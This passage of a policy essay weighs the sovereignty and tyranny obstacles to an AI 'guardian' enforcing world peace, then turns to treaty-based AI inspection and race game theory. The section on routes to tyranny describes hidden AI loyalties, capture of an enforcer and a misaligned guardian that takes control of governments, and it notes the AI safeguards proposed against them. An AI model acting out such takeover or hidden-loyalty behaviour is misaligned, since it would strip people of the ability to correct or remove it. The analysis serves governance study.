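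Hoffmann also doubted the comparison with a police force. Citing the political scientist Inis Claude, he noted that a world government facing a rebellious group would resemble a national government facing a minority much more than an officer facing one troublemaker. Governments also protect their allies. Hoffmann could imagine the United States supporting a UN force to separate the two sides in Angola or South Africa, but not an expedition against an American ally. An AI would carry out such an expedition without hesitating, but the United States would first have to agree to an AI with the power to do so.

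### Whether states can create a community

Niebuhr's critics reply that nations themselves formed when groups that had once fought each other merged. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) points out that anyone who predicted a political and economic union of France and Germany seventy years earlier would have seemed insane. The political theorist Daniel Deudney argues that small political units have always merged once weapons made fighting between them too destructive, and that it would be surprising if the same did not happen to the whole planet. The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt expects states' struggle for recognition to produce a shared identity and eventually a world state. Even Niebuhr concluded around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, although he could not say how to get one.

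The European Union is good evidence that old enemies can build common institutions. But it began with coal, steel and trade, and its members have kept control of their own security and defence, which is the one power a security-only authority would need from the start.

The American founding is a closer analogy, because thirteen states that called themselves sovereign gave up the right to make war and treaties on their own. Opponents of world government answer that these states already formed a community. An essay published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, contrasts the colonists, who were "one people", with nations with different languages, customs and religions and a history of hostility. The colonists had also just fought a war together against Britain, the kind of common enemy that Niebuhr thought could unite people.

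The Constitution also solved the problem of enforcement in a way that a security-only authority could not easily copy. A confederation, according to Time's *Freedom from Attack*, has only the strength that its members lend it, which they can withdraw. A government with strength of its own has to deal directly with individuals, whom it can tax and jail. The American federal government does this through its courts and marshals, so it can usually enforce a law without confronting a state. But governments wage wars, so an authority that exists only to prevent war would have to confront them. A guardian could make enforcement less bloody by targeting only weapons and commanders, but it would still face a population that might support its own government's cause.

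The founders did not say whether a state could leave the union, and Americans settled the question in a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers. The night-watchman proposal cites the founders' compromises over slavery as a precedent for unattractive bargains. Those compromises created a union, but they left the dispute over slavery to grow until the union broke apart 72 years after the new government began work. The founding shows that sovereign states can merge if they already have a good deal in common, and that a dispute they leave unsettled can later destroy the union.

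An AI that belonged to no state and threatened all of them might give today's governments a common enemy. Atomic weapons never did, because they belonged to rival states and divided the people who feared them. An uncontrolled AI could be equally dangerous to everyone, which is probably the best reason to think that Niebuhr's argument has less force now than in 1949. But the fear might not last if the founders trusted their AI enforcer to contain other AI systems, since they would no longer face the enemy that united them.

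### What a state would give up

Sovereignty covers several powers, and the forms of AI enforcer would affect them differently.

| Power | Unarmed AI inspector | Machine force under a council | AI guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on war | The state decides | The council can use force to stop the state | The mandate decides |
| Interpreting the rules | Each state decides for itself | The council decides | The guardian decides, or a panel it obeys |
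| Controlling territory | The state, apart from agreed inspections | The state, unless the council sends in the force | The state, unless the guardian finds a violation |
| Leaving | As the treaty allows | As the treaty allows, if the council respects it | Only as the mandate allows |

A better enforcer would make the most difference to states' power to decide on war. States formally gave up much of that power in 1945, when the UN Charter forbade them to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. But they have kept their weapons and still judge for themselves when self-defence begins. The historian Campbell Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that in 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up its atomic project without an ironclad guarantee that the other was permanently disarmed. The American Joint Chiefs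 of Staff thought that even a "99% guarantee" was not good enough. A guardian could give a stronger guarantee, because it would protect a disarmed state even if a rival had cheated.

Protection is not enough to make an authority acceptable. Craig uses Wendt's definition of a world state, which requires a monopoly of force, acceptance by its subjects, the power to make and enforce law over them, and the ability to act as a single agent. AI could supply the monopoly of force and the ability to act as a single agent, but acceptance would have to come from the nations it governed. Craig expects nations to refuse any world government that one of them effectively dominates, and Stalin wanted to know who would run the atomic authority. Using a machine without a nationality would settle part of that question, but someone would still have to write its mandate.

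That makes the power to interpret the rules more important. Governments now argue after a war about who started it, and often nobody has to accept the result. A guardian would have to reach a conclusion before it acted, perhaps within minutes, and its action would settle the argument. Hoffmann saw an advantage in informal restraints over law, because breaking them is less likely to cause a crisis. He compared law to a plate-glass window, which makes a noise and brings the police when broken. Governments sometimes prevent a war by pretending not to notice a violation. A guardian could do this only if its mandate allowed it, and the violator's rival could then demand the same leniency.

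AI would change states' control of their territory less than their power to decide on war. It might let inspectors learn what they need while exposing fewer secrets, but they would still need the state's permission to enter. An AI enforcer would also need permission to use force inside the country. Governments have often allowed foreign troops on their soil, usually keeping the right to ask them to leave.

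### Taiwan and the meaning of aggression

Even a mandate limited to preventing aggression would require the enforcer to judge who is sovereign in disputed places such as Taiwan. The island has had its own government and army since 1949. The Chinese government regards it as a province, and in 2005 passed a law authorising "non-peaceful means" to prevent its secession. About a dozen states recognise the government in Taipei. The United States recognises the one in Beijing and sells weapons to Taiwan, but takes no position on who is sovereign there.

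Suppose the Chinese navy starts stopping and searching every merchant ship bound for Taiwan. In 1974 the UN General Assembly defined aggression as one state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another, and listed blockades as an example. If Taiwan is a state, the navy is committing aggression. If Taiwan is a province, the navy is enforcing Chinese customs law, and an outsider who tries to stop it is the aggressor. The Assembly added a note that the word "state" did not prejudge questions of recognition. Diplomats could leave the question open because nobody had to apply the definition automatically. An AI enforcer would need an answer before it could classify the navy's actions as aggression or law enforcement.

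Greater intelligence would not help an AI enforcer determine whether a blockade of Taiwan was lawful. Beijing and Taipei could agree about the position of every ship and still disagree about the blockade's lawfulness, because their dispute is about authority. The founders would have to tell the AI which view to adopt, and every instruction they could give it has a drawback.

Governments could tell an AI enforcer to protect only members of the United Nations. This would leave Taiwan unprotected, because the People's Republic has held China's seat since 1971. Or they could forbid anyone to send armed forces across the lines that armies now hold, whatever the legal claims. This rule would be the easiest to verify and would protect Taiwan, but Beijing would lose the option of unification by force, which it has never renounced. It would also bar Ukraine from using force to retake Crimea, which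 Russia seized in 2014.

The founders could instead make the exception for Taiwan that the night-watchman design allows. If the guardian also stopped the United States from defending the island, the exception would give Beijing what it wanted. If American forces were free to fight, the mandate would not cover the war between nuclear powers that the founders most needed to prevent. The exception would not be neutral in either case. Taiwan would presumably have no vote on it, since the founding powers would write the mandate.

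Leaving the text vague would not work either. American ambiguity about defending Taiwan has helped keep the peace because Beijing cannot find out what Washington would do. Founders with access to the AI's training would surely want to test it on a simulated blockade, and the ambiguity would be gone once both governments had seen how it behaved.

A better compromise would forbid Beijing to use force and Taipei to declare independence, and allow Taiwan's status to change only if both agreed. The AI could help by holding Beijing to the bargain long after the officials who signed it had retired. But it would also have to decide what counted as a declaration of independence, and what to do if Taiwan's voters chose one. Stopping them by force would be a kind of governing that a security-only authority should not do. The two sides would also have to agree to the compromise first, which they have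 been free to do for decades.

### Secession and mass killing inside a state

The same difficulty arises whenever part of a country tries to leave. A guardian watching the United States in 1861 would have had to decide whether Lincoln's army was invading the South or putting down a rebellion. Hoffmann discussed a case from his own time, Katanga, where in November 1961 the Security Council explicitly authorised force only to expel mercenaries. He thought this caution showed how hard it was to find political support for a more positive aim, and how hard it was in practice for UN troops to stay within the limit. Fourteen months later, the troops had ended the secession. An AI might have kept to the limit more strictly, but that would have favoured the rebels, because Katanga might have remained outside the Congolese government's control for longer.

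Mass killing creates a harder choice. In 1971 the Pakistani army killed civilians on a huge scale in East Pakistan, until India invaded and the territory became independent as Bangladesh. A guardian that only protected borders would have made the victims worse off than they were without one, because it would have kept the Indian army out and left the Pakistani army free to continue.

The founders could add genocide to the mandate, as the night-watchman proposal does. But the 1948 Genocide Convention defines the crime by the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The guardian would therefore have to watch how governments treat their own people and judge what their leaders intend. Governments facing rebellions at home would feel threatened by that power even if they had no intention of committing genocide. Leaving it out would make agreement easier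 but would protect some murderous governments. Founders who disagree about when outsiders may intervene would also disagree about whether the mandate should include this power.

### The right to leave

Governments usually limit the risk of signing a treaty by keeping a way to leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examines how this might work for an agreement that capped the computing power used to train an AI system, and compares such an agreement with earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. Those treaties mostly dealt with what happens when one member wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had.

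The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty both let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members have never accepted that withdrawal as valid. These cases show how little a withdrawal clause can protect the other members. But Finke argues that states are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little freedom, especially when they expect their views of the danger to change quickly.

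Finke recommends that the AI agreement last five years and allow withdrawal at four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match its members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest builders have taken about four months to finish a large one, so the members would have time to respond. If no outside country could develop advanced AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was relatively successful. That treaty is an odd precedent for having no exit, since any member could end it after about fourteen years by giving two years' notice, as Japan did.

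A guardian could not offer such a clause to every member, because a government planning an invasion would give notice of withdrawal, wait four months and attack. Under the night watchman's consensus rule, a single state that changed its mind would have to stay.

The UN Charter also has no withdrawal clause, and nearly every state has joined. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member of such a treaty can normally leave only if all the parties consent, if they meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances may also justify leaving, but only under strict conditions. Yet Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 and came back the next year. Governments can accept a treaty without an exit clause because they know that nobody is likely to stop them from leaving. A guardian would be able to stop them,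 so they would be committing to much more if they accepted its mandate without an exit clause.

The commitment might be easier to accept if the guardian's authority lapsed after some years unless the founders renewed it. However, Finke's analysis suggests that AI developers who expected an agreement to expire would prepare to resume work. Governments that expected the guardian's authority to lapse would likewise prepare to rearm, and each would fear that its rivals had prepared more. A long term with an early decision on renewal would reduce this problem, but the founders would then be accepting much of the original commitment.

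### Whether a narrow mandate is cheap enough

Supporters of a guardian can reply that states would give up less than these difficulties suggest. Wendt argues that a world state could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he does not think it would even have to abolish national armies. Most governments have no plans to invade anyone. The right to make war is of little use to a small country beside a powerful one, and a protector that could not be bribed or distracted might leave that country more independent than it is now. If the protector also enforced the rules impartially, the country would not need to please a patron to be defended.

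Niebuhr's plan for the post-war world was less cautious than his later reputation suggests. In the Spectator article, he wanted the victorious great powers to form the core of a world community through a bold general agreement that would be more than an alliance but less than a League. He criticised realists who were so absorbed by the permanent problems of politics that they underestimated what was new. A guardian founded by the United States and China would follow this route more closely than that of the American Constitution. But according to Hoskins's study of his work, Niebuhr also thought that smaller nations needed real power to resist the great ones, and that justice depended on a balance of power. Smaller nations would have nothing with which to balance the power of a guardian.

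The reply is weakest for the great powers, whose consent matters most. Wendt concedes that they may resist a world state because the present system gives them privileges. He expects those privileges to erode as smaller states and groups acquire more destructive weapons, but that could take a long time. The United States, Russia and China can now shield their allies from the Security Council. An enforcer that treated every invasion alike would end that protection, so these powers might accept a slightly biased enforcer more readily than a truly impartial one.

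Sovereignty would remain a serious obstacle to founding any AI enforcer with power over war. A narrow mandate would win over many small and middle-sized states, and a machine without a nationality would ease suspicion about who was giving the orders. But the founders would still have to agree on Taiwan and on when outsiders may act inside a state. With a guardian, they would also have to give up the right to leave, so on that point agreement would be harder to reach than it was for past treaties. An unarmed inspector would require states to give up far less, since they could ignore its findings or withdraw.

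Once running, a guardian strong enough to overcome resistance could enforce its rules despite national sovereignty. But it would still be enforcing its founders' decision about who is sovereign where, and a nation that rejected that decision would experience the guardian's peacekeeping as conquest. A machine force would act only when its council agreed, so members could still protect their sovereignty by voting against action. An inspector would depend on governments at every stage.

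## The case that the obstacles protected people from tyranny

No nation could remove an enforcer strong enough to force unwilling nations to keep the peace. Some philosophers and economists therefore think the world may have been lucky that earlier plans for world government failed. The national armies, vetoes and jealousy between governments that made wars hard to prevent also made it hard for anyone to rule everybody.

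### Kant, Rawls and Caplan

Immanuel Kant gave the argument its classic form in 1795, in the First Supplement to *Perpetual Peace*. He wrote that independent states are in a condition of war unless a federation keeps the peace among them, but that even this condition is better than merging them under one power, because "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent". Kant thought a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism, stifle whatever good its subjects were capable of, and finally fall into anarchy. He preferred a peace that nations maintained by balancing and competing with one another.

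Scholars disagree about what kind of world state Kant opposed. In *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), Pauline Kleingeld argues that he opposed only one created by violence. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* replies that despotism depends on how a state governs now rather than how it began, since Kant himself accepted that civil societies had usually begun in violence. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant's warning would not apply to an AI enforcer that every state had freely accepted. On the other reading, the states' consent would not protect them from despotism afterwards.

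AI would change the most important step in Kant's argument, which is that laws weaken as a government's territory grows. Human officials may become slack or corrupt far from the capital, but copies of one AI system could apply the same rule in Lima and in Lagos. Distance would not weaken the rule, whether it was good or bad, so a despotism might never decay into the anarchy that Kant expected.

In *The Law of Peoples*, the American philosopher John Rawls followed Kant in expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions and peoples constantly fought for their freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the political scientist Kenneth Waltz for a similar view, that opposition to a world tyranny might lead to endless civil wars. A guardian that controlled the world's major weapons could probably prevent those wars, leaving despotism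 as the remaining danger. But Rawls was writing about a government with the usual legal powers of a central government, and a security-only authority would have far fewer.

The economist Bryan Caplan asked why totalitarian regimes have not lasted, and whether that was only luck. Hitler lost a war, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. In a 2005 summary of his argument on Econlib, Caplan wrote that a totalitarian regime needs to find successors who share its beliefs. As long as freer countries exist, it has to expose its future leaders to them or fall behind, and this exposure weakens the leaders' faith in the system. A totalitarian world state would not have this problem, because no other countries would exist. Caplan concluded that the great political danger is movement towards world government.

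Caplan later estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. On Econlib (2008), he added that exaggerated fears of other disasters might be used to justify creating one. But he also wrote that, of all the horrors in the book to which he had contributed, only nuclear war gave him pause. A security-only authority would exist largely to prevent nuclear war. We can't use Caplan's estimate to judge whether such an authority would be worth the risk, because the estimate covers every possible future, including those in which nobody founds a world authority.

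One of Caplan's readers argued that governments already ignore the limits in their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Another replied that despots need a foreign enemy to justify their powers, and that a world government would not have one. Like the first reader, the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government.

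These arguments have less force against a security-only authority. The authority itself would have no rival, but countries still would, so people could move from a harsh country to a freer one, and the officials of a dictatorship could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

### How AI would weaken the usual limits on a regime

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that have destabilised governments: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological and social change, and internal rebellion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that these would not necessarily limit an institution run by advanced AI, but they leave open how likely anyone is to build one.

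Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. A foreign power can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns during its isolation, but its government went back to them after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world authority would have no foreign powers to fear. A guardian that protected every border would also protect the dictators inside them, as it would have protected the Pakistani army in East Pakistan.

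The evidence on whether ageing limits tyranny is mixed. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, possibly because dictators so often lose power in other ways first. If AI prevented coups and invasions, death would become a much more important limit on a dictator's rule, and an AI guardian would not die. A machine force under a human council would keep some of this protection, since the council's members would still grow old and be replaced by people with different views.

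Technological and social change can shift power towards people with new values. Farming led people to live in larger groups and gave hierarchies an advantage, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. But a new technology can bring down a ruling group only if the group's opponents are already nearly as strong. An AI enforcer that controlled the development of advanced AI would also control the technology most likely to threaten it. Societies would continue to change, but the enforcer's mandate would change with them only if its amendment rules allowed it.

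Finnveden and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rebellion. Some depend on the regime's own soldiers or police, and aligned AI forces would rule these out. Others succeed against loyal security forces, which requires rebels strong enough to defeat them. A dominant institution could keep rebels from becoming that strong by watching for threats. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. Finnveden and colleagues infer that a dominant institution could eventually afford an AI to watch every person on Earth.

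They doubt the institution would need to go that far. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its reach. A security-only authority would have to prevent the building of such weapons as part of its ordinary work, and a guardian that supervised other AI systems would also do much of the work of preventing rivals. The guardian's legitimate duties would therefore give it most of the surveillance it would need to stay in power forever.

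This could lead to lock-in, where some feature of society becomes so fixed that later generations cannot change it. Some lock-in is intended, because the plan's supporters want the end of war to be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues also point out that some stability may be needed to keep bad values from becoming permanent, and that a very stable institution could still let people change its policies by voting. But they think lock-in could happen gradually. An institution might first make itself secure for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and so on, so its opponents might never have one decisive step to resist.

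### Three routes to tyranny

An AI enforcer could lead to tyranny if a faction captured it, its mandate grew, or it was misaligned. The best account of capture comes from work on national coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled Coups* that people who seized power in the past always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. They identify three sources of risk: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems built with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to far more capable AI than anyone else has.

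An enforcer could have any of these weaknesses. A machine force might take orders from whoever controlled the council. A developer might secretly train a guardian to obey one government, and the guardian might pass that loyalty on when it helped build its successor. The third weakness would be part of the design, because a guardian has to be stronger than any state. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful AI among several groups. The founders could adopt the rules and the audits. Sharing powerful AI would be harder, because a guardian could not do its job if several governments had AI of equal strength.

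A faction might also gain control before any treaty existed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would choose the rules its AI follows and would probably keep the right to change them. If the AI rapidly improved itself to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed. A private company is the least likely to get this far, because its government could take it over, while a coalition of governments is the hardest for outsiders to stop. Forethought presents the scenario as speculative but thinks the evidence cannot rule it out.

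On the second route, an institution gains power without a conspiracy, by interpreting its task broadly. Governments created the UN Security Council to deal with threats to peace, and in September 2001 it interpreted that task as allowing it to require every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Few governments objected, because the purpose seemed urgent and reasonable. Founders of an AI enforcer could face many requests to broaden its task in the same way, for example to stop cyberattacks or dangerous biological research.

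Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) shows how quickly an enforcer's duties can accumulate. It suggests that every spacecraft sent to settle another star should carry a superintelligent watchman to stop the colonists from seizing other people's resources, causing suffering on an astronomical scale, or running experiments that might destroy the universe. The watchman would also enforce contracts with distant colonies for anyone who asked, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves. Each of these duties has a sensible purpose, but enforcing contracts and collecting taxes goes far beyond keeping the peace.

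On the third route, the enforcer itself pursues goals that its founders did not intend. Even without hating anyone or wanting to rule, an enforcer that had learned to minimise the chance of war might control who came to power in each country because that was the surest method. One commenter on *AI-enabled Coups* argued that a human takeover would make this failure more likely. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power, and they cannot easily use other people to keep it under control. A faction that captured an enforcer might therefore lose power to it.

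### Whether a machine without ambition could be a tyrant

Supporters of a guardian have a strong reply to Kant and Caplan, who were worried about human rulers. Goertzel argued that power corrupts people because of their psychology, which a machine need not share. The founders could also compare the guardian's conduct with its written mandate, which would make it more open to inspection than any human police force has been. If its only task were to stop invasions, it would have no reason to interfere with what people read or how they voted.

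In its August 2026 note on space colonies, Forethought says that we should not trust any government today with such extensive surveillance, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. But it expects people eventually to be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified tasks. Forethought supports the watchmen on that basis, and says it would probably oppose them if nobody could get strong guarantees that they would enforce only the narrow code.

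That condition is demanding, and it applies just as strongly on Earth. A guardian that met it would be much less dangerous than any human regime with the same power. Governments that could not verify that a guardian met it would have to trust its builders, much as Stalin would have had to trust the staff of an atomic authority.

Even a machine with no ambition of its own could serve ambitious people. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, makes this point about the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model, Claude. The document tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at any time. The essay compares the company to Frederick the Great, an enlightened king whose values did not bind his successors. A guardian's mandate has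 the same weakness if one group can retrain the guardian. The founders could inspect the current text and still not know what that group might later tell the machine to do.

The founders could prevent this by making the mandate impossible to change, but their mistakes would then last for ever. Kant suggested a constitution that sets people's selfish aims against one another. He thought that even a "race of devils" could organise a state this way if they were intelligent, because each might want to exempt himself from the law, but the others would stop him. People under a single guardian would lose this protection. They would be safe as long as the guardian was reliable, but nobody could check its power if it was not.

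### Safeguards against capture and lock-in

Building several enforcers with different designs could restore some checks. Forethought considers this for space colonies and finds a trade-off between diversity and security. A bug in a shared design could affect every enforcer, but using many designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed, and a single failure could destroy everything within reach.

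Suppose five designs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If each design guards a different star system, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If one design guards all five systems, the chance is only 5 per cent, but a flaw would then appear in every system.

The trade-off is less severe on Earth, because all five enforcers could watch the same territory. The founders could require three of them to agree before any used force. A wrongful attack would then need at least three flawed systems, which has a chance of about 0.12 per cent if flaws are independent. A faction would also have to capture three systems instead of one. But the flaws might not be independent, since developers often use similar data and methods. A 1 per cent chance of a flaw common to all five would be a bigger danger than three separate failures. The vote would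 also offer little protection if one enforcer could overpower the other four. Nor would it stop a mandate from growing, because all five would enforce the same text.

Time limits handle that problem better. Forethought's January 2026 note recommends that a multinational AI project begin under temporary rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after some years. Its precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. When Intelsat began in 1964, the American company Comsat held about 61 per cent of the votes. Under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could have more than 40 per cent. So a dominant founder can give up control when the temporary rules expire. But the Americans needed other countries' ground stations and telephone traffic, and a government that controlled a guardian would need much less from its partners.

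A time limit would also fail against an enforcer that a faction had captured or that pursued its own goals, since somebody would have to make it stop. The space watchmen might switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the rest. Countries on Earth will always be within reach of one another, so there is no equally safe moment to turn a guardian off. Governments that expected the guardian to expire would also have reason to prepare for that, as with Finke's treaty.

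Forethought warns that a code that is too broad and too hard to change could prevent moral and social progress. If it is too narrow or too easy to change, people will get around it or rewrite it for their own purposes. The night watchman's requirement of consensus among the major powers would make changes very hard. If the great powers of 1900 had founded a guardian, they would probably have told it to protect their colonial borders, and any one of them could later have blocked an amendment. The founders could instead make it easier to remove the enforcer's powers than to add new ones. This would slow the growth of its mandate, but an aggressor and its friends might vote to remove the power that would stop them.

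Rules also need someone with the means and motive to defend them. *The Enlightened Absolutists* takes this lesson from the political economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast. After 1688, English kings kept their bargain with Parliament partly because they needed it for money and partly because it might remove them. Founders could make a guardian similarly dependent by letting several countries control its supply of electricity and chips. But a government planning an attack could cut off that supply first. If the guardian could run its own power stations and factories, the founders would lose this check.

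Shared control gives more people a reason to defend the limits. If one member of a coalition became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought suggests giving each country a fixed share of the votes, weighted partly by population, so that a country couldn't gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

The January note also proposes limiting membership to democracies. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. This is weak evidence about a world authority, because people's views on their own government do not show how their diplomats would vote on an international board. The note's better arguments for a limited coalition are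 that a global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and that moving from one ruler to several democracies would spread control far more than moving from several democracies to the whole world.

But a coalition of democracies would be poorly suited to founding a security-only authority, because it would leave out some of the states that others most fear. Forethought recognises that outsiders might steal the AI, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project to avoid being ruled by it, and recommends offering them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Those promises would face the commitment problem that Patell and Guest describe. If the United States and China founded the authority together, each would have a reason to watch the other for signs of capture. Smaller countries would have less protection, since the two might agree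 to dominate everyone else.

### The fear and the danger

Safeguards make a world government easier to found only if governments trust them. In 1946 the Soviet physicist Skobeltsyn could have counted the Americans on the staff of an atomic authority. A hidden loyalty in an AI system would be much harder to find, and a government that missed it might never get another chance to resist. An AI guardian would therefore make the fear of tyranny a bigger obstacle than it was to the earlier plans, even though nobody would suspect the machine of wanting luxury for itself. A machine force under a council would cause a similar fear about who controlled the council. An unarmed inspector would cause much less fear, since its worst abuse would be spying.

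Fear of tyranny may not stop a guardian from being founded. Governments in a dangerous AI race might accept one in a hurry, and the project in Forethought's scenario would not need their consent. The level of fear is also a poor guide to the danger, because a great power that expected to control the guardian might have little fear of it while creating most of the danger for everyone else.

The danger of tyranny is serious enough to count against a permanent guardian until its builders can meet Forethought's condition and show that no single group can change its mandate. AI might make small abuses such as bribery less common, but a captured or misaligned guardian could be worse than any past tyranny because the usual ways of ending one would no longer work. The old obstacles protected people from that danger, but they also left nuclear weapons in the hands of rival governments, and a war between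 those governments could kill more people than any tyranny has. Both dangers are good reasons to look for an enforcer that people could still overrule.

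## The case for AI inspectors with force left to states

Several recent proposals leave force to national governments, so no world body would need an army, and inspectors without weapons could not rule anyone. AI systems would help governments monitor one another. If one government broke the rules, the others would find out in time to respond with their own sanctions, off-switches or missiles.

The most detailed of these proposals deal only with the development of superintelligence, which they treat much as diplomats in 1946 treated the atomic bomb. The proposals would not stop an ordinary invasion, so they would do only part of what a security-only authority would do. But if governments could control such a tempting weapon by watching one another, the case for a world enforcer would be much weaker.

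### When information is enough

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care most about their own survival. The losing side would then have reason to attack before the winner finished. A system able to overwhelm any army would also threaten its builders if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy. A well-informed government should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

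This preference creates what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the outcome's value to country A, then to country B. The numbers are from Katzke and Futerman's paper, with the order reversed in the two unequal pairs. As printed in the paper, those pairs would make holding back the best choice whatever the other country did, so there would be no dilemma.

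| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Many people assume instead that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It would become one if the reward for racing alone rose from 2 to 12.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country now does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 1, although both could have had 10.

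In the trust dilemma, a country races only because it fears the other will, so good information can remove the reason to race. With the numbers in the first table, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that B will hold back too. But the table scores being left behind as 0, and governments fear it more than that. If it scores −100 instead, A has to be about 93 per cent sure that B will hold back. The inspectors' job would be to provide that confidence.

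Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that races out of fear. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and counts both as the worst possible outcome, so it goes ahead. If inspectors could reduce the risk from China to 5 per cent, the United States would stop without being threatened.

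In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection helps only if somebody acts on the findings, but the response need not be severe. If catching a cheat early only restarts the race, giving both countries a payoff of 1, a detection rate of about 18 per cent is enough to make cheating worse than complying on average. This assumes that the other country can still catch up, which it could not do if the cheat had already built a superintelligence.

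Which game a government is playing depends on how much its leaders value racing alone, and that depends on their beliefs. They will value it little if they fear losing control of the machine or being attacked before they finish it, but may value it very highly if they trust their engineers and think their rivals will not dare to attack.

### A ban policed by its members

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction, and the treaty would halt work toward it, possibly for decades. The researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They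 estimate that if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The two countries would therefore lead a coalition open to every state. They would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development. Scher and colleagues propose keeping the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification.

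The main rule limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴, and anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the draft would forbid new training on the scale of models that already existed in 2025. Owners would have to keep any group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. Because better methods can make a small training run as dangerous as a large one, the coalition would also ban some research and use interviews and whistleblowers to check that it had stopped.

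At first, human inspectors would have continuous access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some visits. The United States and China would also keep spying on each other, and the draft explicitly supports their independent efforts to check compliance. The coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans to pressure countries that refused to join or broke the rules, and would disrupt their superintelligence projects if necessary.

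This arrangement looks strong against a third country, since the two leading powers would be acting together against a much weaker one. But a council of two cannot outvote either member. If China broke the agreement, the United States could stop complying too, or attack, but it could do either without a treaty. Scher and colleagues expect fear of superintelligence to make governments keep the agreement, but accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

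### Plan A and the rival's off-switch

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, proposes slowing the development of superintelligence instead of stopping it. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

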